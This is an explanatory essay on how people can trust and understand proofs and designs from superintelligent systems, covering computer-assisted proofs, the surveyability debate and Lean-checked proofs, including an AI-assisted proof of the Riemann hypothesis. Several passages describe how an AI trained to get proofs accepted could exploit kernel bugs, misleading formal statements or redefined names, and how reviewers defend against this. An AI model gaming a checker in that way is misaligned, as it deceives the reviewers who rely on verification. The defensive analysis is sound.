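# Whether a superintelligent system can make its findings understandable to people, and when its explanations deserve trust

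## Knowing that a result is true and understanding why

A superintelligent system is an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts, either in every field or in a single one. When such a system proves a theorem or designs a machine, people have to decide whether to accept a proof or design that they may be unable to read. How they could decide, and whether the system could explain its findings in a form they can follow, are questions for both AI safety research and the philosophy of mathematics, where people have argued about unreadable proofs since the 1970s.

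Mathematicians already face a version of this problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts, The Indian Express reported. It withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. In September, Anthropic had said that its model Claude took 11 days to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer can check. The code is 13 million lines long, so a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it.

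Here, a result is whatever the system delivers for review, whether a theorem with its proof, an algorithm or a technical design, and the reviewer is the human expert who must accept or reject it. An explanation is an account meant to let the reviewer understand why the result holds or works. This is different from evidence that the result holds, and a reviewer can have either without the other.

### What a reviewer may want

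A system might claim that 8,051 is not a prime number and give two factors, 83 and 97. A reviewer who multiplies them and gets 8,051 has full assurance that the claim is true, without needing any insight. The pair of factors is a certificate, which is data that lets a simple, trusted procedure confirm a result without anyone understanding it.

The multiplication doesn't show the reviewer why 8,051 can be factored. The reviewer can see why by noticing that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares a² − b² always factors as (a − b)(a + b), which here gives 83 × 97.

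Now suppose the system had explained instead that 8,051 cannot be prime because it ends in 51, and 51 is 3 times 17. This reasoning fails, because 151 also ends in 51 and is prime, but a hurried reader might accept it because the conclusion is true and the certificate is sound. So the reviewer also wants the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches the result it claims to explain and leaves out nothing that would change the reviewer's decision. The explanation about the last two digits is unfaithful, and multiplying 83 by 97 would not reveal this, because the multiplication checks only the conclusion.

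Understanding a result also gives people a method they can reuse. Someone who understands the difference of squares can factor 9,991 almost at sight (100² − 3², so 97 times 103), whereas knowing only the factors of 8,051 doesn't help with other numbers. For a four-digit number, one person can get assurance, understanding, a faithful account and a reusable method within a few minutes, but for 13 million lines of code, assurance may be all that people can get.

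### The result and the way to it

The explanation by squares is equally good however the system found the factors, because it is about the number. The system might have tried the primes one after another, found the two squares, or produced the pair through billions of operations in a neural network that nobody can interpret. Explaining a result and explaining how a system arrived at it are separate tasks, and a reviewer who only has to accept or reject the result does not need to know how the system found it.

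The philosophers Duede and Davey (2025) discuss a real case of the same kind in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. A cap set here is a collection of eight-digit strings, with each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of three in every position. The largest one known had 496 members until 2023, when Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a language model to find one with 512. The model wrote short Python programs that build candidate sets, a second program ran and scored them, and the better ones went back to the model for the next round. Nobody can say why the model wrote the lines it wrote, but anyone can inspect the set. Duede and Davey think a mathematician can easily survey it, which is a little generous, because a full check covers 130,816 pairs of strings. Each pair determines the one string that would complete a forbidden triple,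 and the check is whether that string is in the set. A dozen lines of ordinary code can do this, and in principle a patient person could too.

### Two proofs that nobody could read through

The four colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. The question reached the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1852 (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*). In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe published a short proof that anyone in the field could read. The proof was wrong, but mathematicians accepted it for over a decade (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

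Kempe's proof contained a mistake, but later mathematicians still used his plan. It starts by supposing that some map needs five colours and taking the smallest such map. The next step is to list local arrangements of regions so that every map of this kind must contain at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a list unavoidable. The last step is to show that each arrangement is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest five-colour map because one could shrink it, colour the smaller map with four colours and carry the colouring back. If everything on an unavoidable list is reducible, there is no smallest five-colour map, and hence no five-colour map at all. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) points out that Kempe believed four cases would do. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed 1,834, and in 1976 they used a computer to establish that each was reducible.

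Secco and Pereira report Appel's recollection that the audience at an early Berkeley talk on the proof of the four-color theorem split by age. People over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct. In the 1980s an engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error while checking the details. Appel and Haken replied that the result still held, and published a routine for correcting errors.

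Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, met a harsher reception. It combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculation. After years of review, the referees of the *Annals of Mathematics* had not found it wrong, but they had run out of ways to check it and could not certify it as a whole. Computers are only part of the trouble. A survey of such "megaproofs" in the magazine *Science* also included the classification of finite simple groups, a 10,000-page project whose many authors finished it in 1980 but later had to do more work to complete it.

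Hales turned to a proof assistant, a program that checks a proof step by step after people have written it as code. For example, few readers would need more than the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even, but a user proving it in a proof assistant must first define "even" (n is even if there is a whole number k with n = 2k), then state the theorem, then supply the steps. If a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2(k + m), and k + m is the whole number needed to meet the definition. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, works this way, and its users have built a shared library of checked definitions and theorems that new proofs can use.

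Translating a proof into such code is called formalisation. According to Hales, as cited by The Indian Express, formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines. Georges Gonthier had formalised the proof of the four colour theorem by 2005, using the proof assistant Coq.

Doubts about either theorem have mostly died away since. Cook (2026) writes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that everyone is satisfied the four colour theorem is true, but that nobody has a proof a person could read to see why four colours suffice. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that a more intelligible and more convincing proof would take more computing, ideally a single run of a program whose correctness a proof checker had confirmed. Proofs have since become more convincing, as he expected,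 but they still don't show people why the theorem is true.

### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof of the four colour theorem had changed the meaning of the word "proof". Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument in roughly these steps.

- A mathematical proof, in the traditional sense, has three marks. It convinces. It is surveyable, meaning short and clear enough for a person to go through and check as a whole. And it is formalisable, meaning that one could write it out as a deduction in a formal language.
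- The four colour proof convinces and is formalisable, but nobody can survey it, since no one could verify the machine's calculations in a lifetime.
- What fills the gap is confidence in the machine, and that confidence rests on empirical facts about how well such machines and programs work.
- So the computer run is a kind of experiment. The four colour theorem is the first mathematical proposition that people know a posteriori, from experience, where they know the rest a priori, by reasoning alone.

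If that is correct, mathematics loses its special standing among the sciences, including its claim to greater certainty than any natural science. Tymoczko also imagined a supercomputer that produces a proof that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. The proof is so long and complex that mathematicians can follow it only in the most general terms, and he asked whether they should believe it.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's argument does not become a proof in some new sense when a student cannot follow it, and neither does a machine's argument that no mathematician can follow. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his key claim that "surveyability is not part of what it is to be a proof". He seems right about what the word "proof" means, but his claim is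 less helpful to a reviewer, whose job is to verify proofs, because he grants in the same passage that people need to survey a proof in order to verify it.

Part of the dispute comes from Tymoczko's loose use of "survey". Secco and Pereira observe that he sometimes means taking a proof in at a glance and sometimes means checking it line by line, and they borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler to clarify the term. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why steps of that kind suffice for the theorem. Readers of Appel and Haken's 1976 proof can see why an unavoidable list of reducible arrangements would prove the theorem, but they cannot go through the arrangements themselves. A proof that an AI system finds by itself might be neither locally nor globally surveyable, in which case comparing it to the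 1976 proof would understate how hard it is to understand.

Other critics accepted the empirical element but denied that it mattered much. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker held that calculation has always had an empirical side, whether a person or a machine does it. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report may deserve more trust than a human's report of having found a proof. Kempe's flawed proof, which was accepted for a decade, is a good argument for Prawitz's view. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, distinguishes a computation that proves something from one that only accumulates favourable cases. Extensive calculations support the Riemann hypothesis, but no mathematician considers them a proof.

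In 1998, Tyler Burge argued against the inference that a proof relying on a machine must rest on experiment. In Duede and Davey's restatement of his argument, a mathematician halfway through a long proof asks herself whether she has already established some lemma and remembers that she has. She infers the lemma from the reasoning she remembers. The fact that she remembers it is not a premise in her argument, and she needs neither an experiment on her brain nor statistics on how reliable her memory is. Burge calls memory a rational resource, which a person may trust by default in reasoning unless she learns that it is faulty. A thermometer is an empirical resource, which she may not trust by default. On this view, a computer that carries out the mathematicians' own procedure, only faster, is a rational resource like memory, so the proof does not need Tymoczko's premise about the reliability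 of programs.

Burge later gave up a related view, that a person can know something purely a priori on another's word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he came to regard this view as a large mistake, because the person first has to see or hear the words, which makes the support at least minimally empirical. A mathematician also has to see the computer's verdict on the screen, so the correction seems to apply to computer proofs too, although this is only a small concession to Tymoczko.

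### Opaque systems and transparent checkers

Duede and Davey take Burge's side on the four colour theorem and ask what happens when the machine is a neural network. The feature that did the work in 1976, they argue, was that the program was *mathematically transparent*: Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which case the machine was on and what it was doing to it. (They describe the program as testing whether 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours. That understates the task, which was to establish reducibility, but the argument survives the slip.)

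By contrast, suppose a network trained to sort graphs by whether four colours are enough makes no error on any test graph and then passes all 1,834 cases. Mathematicians would have strong inductive grounds for believing the result, like those they have for trusting a well-tested instrument. But they would not have a priori knowledge, because nobody could say how the network had judged any graph, so nobody could regard it as having done their reasoning for them. Duede and Davey conclude that opaque systems cannot give a priori knowledge directly.

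Their second, surprising claim is that people can know a priori that a theorem is true even when no one understands where its proof came from or could ever check it by hand. They can know this if the opaque system writes out its proof in full as a chain of formal steps and a transparent proof checker confirms that every step applies a standard rule of inference correctly, because the check shows that a correct proof exists. If the system merely asserts that it has a proof and stores nothing, people have only inductive grounds for believing the theorem.

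A reviewer can use a proof checker to confirm that a result is true without learning why it is true. This assurance comes from the checker, so it doesn't depend on the abilities of the system that wrote the proof. But the default trust that Burge extends to a rational resource holds only while nobody has reason to doubt the resource. Training an AI system to get proofs accepted gives such a reason because, unlike anything the 1976 mainframe did, it is a search for outputs that pass the check, including invalid proofs if the check is faulty. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that bugs in Lean's kernel, if exploited, could let invalid reasoning through.

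### Understanding as the aim of mathematics

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston interpreted the controversy over the four colour proof as a sign that people still wanted to understand the proof, as well as know that the theorem is true. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubt. He argued that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, not if they meet a quota of theorems. He compared the desire for answers to that of a beginner who prints out the first 10,000 primes on a computer and then finds that he has no use for them.

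Thurston also gave a reason why formal correctness differs from understanding. He listed seven ways to think of the derivative of a function, among them the slope of a tangent, a rate of change and the best linear approximation near a point, and remarked that the differences fade once someone turns these ideas into precise definitions. A proof checker's kernel doesn't need those differences, but a student who knows only the formal definition is much worse off than one who knows all seven. Formal proofs are now within reach, but when Thurston wrote, he judged them unattainable for the time being and mostly irrelevant, though he expected interactive programs to help people compile them before long.

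*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay tend to forget that Thurston was defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained that he announced a great theorem about three-dimensional spaces with "beautiful but insufficient hints" and never fully published the proof. Their complaint describes the reverse of the four colour case, since Thurston's readers got insight but lacked written assurance that the theorem was true. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from himself.

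One of Thurston's own examples supports them. He wrote in late 1993 that experts had quickly come to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem based on its high-level ideas, well before anyone could check the details. The proof had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed only in 1994. The experts were right about the theorem and the strategy, but they had understood the ideas without realizing that a step was missing.

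Terence Tao, who like Thurston won the Fields Medal, has since made the case for understanding with AI specifically in mind. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimising blindly for it is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", as quoted in The Indian Express. He compared open problems to lighthouses that people steer by while they explore, and said that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the solution does. A machine that solves a problem too early cuts that exploration short. At the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, he had also noted that AI owes its success to the mature theories and textbooks that mathematicians had already built, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*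 (2026).

Tao's argument makes it harder to separate a result from its discovery. A reviewer can accept a theorem without knowing how the machine found it, but if much of the value lay in the route, even a good explanation of the theorem leaves that value out. *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* makes this point about an AI proof that Tao discussed, for which nobody can currently recover the path the machine took. One could object that human papers hide the path too, since, as Thurston says, what mathematicians write down differs from how they think, but readers can at least ask a mathematician about it.

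It is hard to test whether early answers damage a field, and Tao supports the idea with experience and argument rather than measurements. The nearest thing to a case history is in Thurston's essay, though it doesn't involve a machine. As a young man, Thurston proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the most important ones in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and advising students to stay out of it, although, by his account, plenty of approachable questions remained. He blamed the papers, which relied on background that few readers shared. He also blamed himself for assuming that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject and, he admits, to have some theorems left to get credit for.

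He took a different approach to his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. Hardly anyone else had the necessary ideas, so he gave many talks and, every couple of months, sent lecture notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. In the notes, he tried to set down how he really thought. Readers wrote back that the notes were inspiring and beautiful, and that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

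## What a proof assistant settles and what it leaves open

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike Thurston, who gave his readers the ideas and left them to work out the details, Alpöge provided the details with hardly any of the ideas. He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

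Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lies on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If the hypothesis is true, the usual formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number has the smallest possible margin of error.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days before the announcement. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? Because of how Lean checks proofs, a yes to the second question doesn't settle the last two.

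### From proof code to certificate

A very small theorem in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem at_least_two (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ≤ n) : 2 ≤ n := by omega
```

Everything between the name and `:=` is the statement: if a natural number n is at least 3, then n is at least 2. The rest is the proof, here a call to `omega`, a program that searches for proofs of simple facts about whole numbers.

After a successful search, `omega` must still produce a proof term, an expression in Lean's small underlying language that spells out every inference. The kernel then works out what this term proves and compares the result with the theorem's statement. If they match, Lean stores the theorem and later proofs can cite it. Otherwise, the user gets an error. The elaborator is the software that turns shorthand such as `omega` into proof terms. Unlike the kernel, it is huge and users can extend it, as Xataka's *Si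 la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains.

A proof term is therefore a certificate in the same sense as the factors 83 and 97. Lean's chief architect explains in a set of slides (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*) that nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the kernel checks the final term. The kernel applies the same check whether the author is a careful mathematician, a language model or a cheat. If a bug in `omega` or a bluffing author produces a faulty term, a correct kernel rejects it.

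The kernel also accepts axioms without proof, because proofs have to start from something. Lean's standard library relies on three. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick a member of any nonempty collection. `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat things as equal after grouping them by some relation, the way clock arithmetic treats 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock as the same. Mathematicians use all three in ordinary work, mostly without comment.

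Any user can add a fourth axiom in one line, even the Riemann hypothesis itself. The kernel would then accept a "proof" of the hypothesis from that axiom, because the conclusion does follow. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for steps an author wants to leave until later. Reviewers can detect both with a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including `sorry`. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran this command on the five main theorems in Alpöge's archive and found only the three standard axioms.

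### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

No kernel can check whether a formal statement matches the informal one, because the informal statement exists only in people's heads and papers. A person has to read the formal statement, and some of Lean's conventions can mislead a reader. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the library assigns convenient values where an operation would normally be undefined. Dividing 1 by 0 gives 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 50 − 80 is 0.

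Suppose a bank asks an AI system to prove that its software never lets an account go overdrawn, and the system delivers this:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := by omega
```

The code compiles and every kernel will accept it. But the theorem also covers a customer with £50 who takes out £80, because Lean computes the remaining balance as 0. It holds for any withdrawal, so it gives the bank no protection. If the author had declared the two amounts as integers, by writing ℤ instead of ℕ, the difference would be −30 and the theorem could not be proved. The bank's guarantee therefore depends on one letter in the statement, and nothing in the proof shows that the letter is wrong.

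Division can mislead in the same way. "There is a real number x for which 1/x = 0" looks false, but Lean users can prove it in one line by taking x = 0.

A formal statement can also omit something important even when it uses no odd conventions. De Moura's slides describe how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte and at every compression level. This guarantee is valuable, but the theorem doesn't mention size, so a "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The translated library also passed a test suite, and a reviewer would want to know what those tests cover.

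Formal statements of famous problems can also be wrong. In a January 2026 thread among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Tomas Skrivan looked at a formal version of the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, because someone was using it for a claimed solution. He remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated and full of issues, and he thought the statement was wrong. One of his examples was that it makes T, apparently the time up to which a solution lasts, a real number. Real numbers are finite, but the prize problem asks about solutions that last for all time. One thread can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that finding them can depend on an expert happening to look.

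Alpöge avoided most of this risk by proving a statement that he had not written and that was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the project that produced it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

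The negative even numbers are the well-understood exceptions. The zeta function goes to infinity at 1, but Mathlib has to give it some value there, as it does for 1/0, and the condition that s is not 1 keeps that arbitrary value out of the theorem. The 1/2 is also worth checking, because division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, which would turn 1/2 into 0. Here the real part is a real number, so 1/2 means one half.

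This still leaves Mathlib's definition of the zeta function to check, and it is longer than a line. One reason to believe the definition is that Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, an established result about primes in arithmetic progressions, and a badly wrong definition would probably have hindered that proof. A better reason is that, as Maier reports, volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and doesn't mention the zeta function. Under Robin's inequality, the sum of the divisors of every n above 5,040 is less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is about 0.577. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the bound is about 39,878. A reader who distrusts the formal zeta function can read Robin's inequality instead.

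Four of the five theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and govern the distribution of primes in arithmetic progressions. This generalised version is narrower than what many mathematicians call the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", a claim about much broader families of functions.

### Does the code compile?

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 files without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo got the same result, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a page on the proof and its checks.

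Successful compilation alone is weak evidence. Lean compiles files full of `sorry` and only prints warnings. More seriously, compiling a Lean file can run programs its author wrote to extend the elaborator, and a hostile author could use one to tamper with what Lean stores or what the reviewer sees on screen. There is no sign of this in Alpöge's archive, but Maier notes that some of its code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual front-end checks, so only the kernel checks those parts.

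Reviewers dealt with the risk in two ways. Volunteers rebuilt the archive in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and got exactly the same proof. The most important checks run on an export instead of the archive, a plain data file that lists every definition and proof term and contains nothing executable. For the Riemann proof, this file is about 62 gigabytes.

### Does it prove that statement?

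A name in Lean means whatever the files in use define it to mean. An author could define a new function that equals 1 everywhere and call it `riemannZeta`. The Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true of this function because it has no zeros. The final theorem would look the same on the page as the real one, and any kernel would accept a proof of a few words.

Reviewers can catch such substitutions with Comparator, a program from Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Comparator takes a challenge file, which contains only the statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and a solution, which is the author's archive. For the Riemann proof, the challenge file imports only Mathlib. Comparator checks that each theorem in the solution has the same statement as in the challenge, including the definitions behind it, that its proof uses only permitted axioms, and that a kernel accepts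 the proof. Lean users had asked for such challenge files because, as one contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive put it, they "provide a clear target". Without one, people disputing a claimed proof can easily end up arguing about who changed what.

By 20 November, Comparator had confirmed the statements and axioms in one of Sutherland's runs, but its kernels were still running. Another program, con-leche, has a comparison mode that does the same job with independently written code. It went through 51,692 definitions and statements in the challenge and confirmed all five theorems. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, byte for byte, so nobody had altered the library the proof relies on.

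According to Lean FRO, Comparator's guarantee holds only if the sandbox works, the reviewer doesn't run the program from a privileged account, and the kernel is correct. If the reviewer also turns on a second kernel, nanoda, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

### Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

A proof assistant can accept a false proof if it has a bug. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The conjecture, which mathematicians believe is true, says that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you halve it when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and repeat. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because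 it mishandled nested inductive types, a method of defining one kind of data in terms of another. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which every statement follows. The developers published a fix within an hour of his report.

A second bug came to light in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a tiny "proof" of the theorem as checked. Anthropic's genuine proof had taken 13 million lines. The bug affects every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann archive. A clean compile in that version therefore couldn't settle Buzzard's fourth question, even with the axioms in order.

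More testing only partly protects against kernel bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a second Lean kernel, observes that bugs which let false proofs through are rare and tend to be in areas the developer never thought to test. Someone else writing a kernel from scratch may think of those cases, or may make different mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. A false proof would then have to get past several programs with different flaws.

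By the morning of 22 November, Sutherland's page and Maier's account gave these results for the original proof:

| Checker | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | C++ | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Rust | accepted the whole export, in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Lean | accepted the whole export, in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | accepted the whole export |
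| lean4lean | Lean | accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels, whole export | C++ | still running |

Older versions of con-leche and con-ron had declined to check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, but no checker rejected the proof.

It is harder to say how independent these programs are. Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena* runs Lean checkers on valid proofs and on 97 invalid ones. In the round under way in late November, six of the 36 checkers accepted the same invalid proof. Judging by their names, only some of the six are closely related, so different programmers do sometimes make the same mistake. None of the programs in the table accepted any of the invalid proofs, although con-leche and con-ron each declined to process three. The versions tested in late November may differ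 from the ones that checked the Riemann proof, and the arena can only test for errors that someone has already thought of.

Con-leche and con-ron also have a formal proof that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, though anyone who relies on it is relying on whatever program checked it. If the Riemann proof were wrong, several separately written kernels would all have to mistakenly accept it, including two that were formally proved unable to make that mistake. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero", which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

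### The joint statement and the prize

On 21 November, one day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis are correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their "full confidence" in the proof. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis. The evidence for the four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions comes from the checks by Sutherland, Rubinstein and others.

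The communities issued their statement before all the checks had finished. Torres's summary of the statement lists Lean's kernel among the checkers that accepted the exported proof, but Maier reported a day later that Lean's default and paranoid kernels were still checking the full export. The two accounts may refer to different runs. The kernel stages of the full Comparator run, which Buzzard had been waiting for, had not finished either.

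Later results have made the missing verdicts less important. The derivation of Robin's inequality, which contains Alpöge's proof, has passed a full Comparator run, although reviewers can choose which kernels such a run uses. On 26 November, a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems passed with all six kernels, including the default and paranoid ones. Even if the slow runs on the original had found a problem, the theorems would now have another proof.

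The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has been more cautious. In December its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Any award will come only after formal verification is complete, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The outlet's earlier *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the rules also require a solution to appear in a qualifying outlet, win general acceptance among mathematicians and then stand for two years after publication. It is unclear whether mathematicians have accepted a proof, in the sense the rules intend, if they have accepted only the results of the programs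 that checked it.

### Results without a complete formal proof

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a very different proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in the draft, and he added a note to his post. Readers could at least see Masullo's argument, unlike Alpöge's, but neither its length nor months of expert attention had established whether it was right.

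OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts fall between these two cases. The company supplied Lean proofs for many of them and warned that the rest might contain errors. Formal checking would have caught the error behind the three manuscripts it withdrew. Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the sign error, and the two manuscripts that relied on the faulty theorem could not have cited it without a visible `sorry` or extra axiom, because a theorem becomes available only after the kernel accepts its proof.

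A Lean file next to a manuscript is less reassuring than it looks, though. According to Torres, Buzzard pointed out in mid-November that nobody had yet run the tests for his last two questions on many of the October results. The code also may not follow the written argument. Mathematicians found, for example, that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the proof in the paper. In such a case, the code may well establish the theorem, but it gives no assurance about the text that people will read and learn from.

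The Yang–Mills problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Outsiders can do even less with a claimed 1,147-page proof of this one, because it remains unpublished and experts have neither text to read nor code to check with a kernel.

Formal checking and human understanding have gone together before. In 2020, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he still had some small doubts about it. According to slides from Lean FRO (2026), a team under Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant for finding a way through "the thick jungle that this proof is". But the team began with a proof that two people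 had written and could answer questions about. Alpöge has said that he has not mastered large parts of his own proof, and in late November, according to Maier, nobody could explain it from beginning to end.

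## Whether some results have no explanation a person could follow

Nobody could explain the Riemann proof in the days after its release, but people may just have needed more time. Some writers make the stronger claim that certain results have no explanation a person could follow, no matter how long people study them or how much the system helps. Their arguments come from computer science, logic and the philosophy of mind, and they imply quite different limits.

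### Accuracy against simplicity

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues for two limits on what people can learn from advanced AI systems. Unexplainability means that for certain decisions, no explanation is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions, no person could completely understand any 100 per cent accurate explanation. The two definitions are nearly equivalent, but he supports them with different arguments.

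- A neural network's decision depends on a huge number of factors, which can include billions of weights.
- An explanation that reports all of them is just a copy of the network, and nobody can follow it.
- An explanation that reports only some of them is inaccurate, because the others also contributed.
- So for some decisions, no explanation is both accurate and comprehensible.

His example is a mortgage lender whose neural network uses 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation with all 100 facts and every weight would be of little use to anyone. One that cites only the two most important facts is easy to follow, but the other 98 also affected the decision, and the network might have decided differently based on those two alone.

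The third premise is the weak one, because an explanation can be incomplete without being inaccurate. Suppose the lender's system adds up points and approves anyone who scores over 50. An applicant gets 80 points for her income and repayment record, and the other 98 facts can take away at most 20 points in total. An explanation that gives just these numbers is short and true, and it leaves out nothing that could have changed the decision. Many real networks have no such simple bound, but whether a short and accurate explanation exists still depends on the particular decision and can't be determined by counting the weights.

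Yampolskiy's definitions concern only "certain decisions", and he accepts that people can understand an AI system that plays noughts and crosses. By the end of the paper he has gone further, and writes that a "non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable". The explanation of why 8,051 factors, as a difference of two squares, is a small counterexample. (So is his own paper, if one believes the joke in its acknowledgements that the subject is "accurately explained and completely comprehensible".)

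A reviewer also needs to know whether the argument covers results or only the systems that find them. Yampolskiy writes that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it is correct. For example, a chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Like the difference of squares, this explanation doesn't depend on how the system found its answer, so the argument about weights applies to understanding the program but not the move. The mortgage decision is harder to explain because there is no such proof, and the weights may be the only grounds for it.

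His argument for incomprehensibility does cover results. He points out that proofs can be arbitrarily long, and so too long for anyone to survey. Even the checkmate could be hard to follow. If the opponent has three possible replies on each of the 11 turns before the end, a complete proof has to deal with 3^11, or 177,147, lines of play. Whether a person could follow it depends on whether those lines fall into a few groups, each handled by a single idea.

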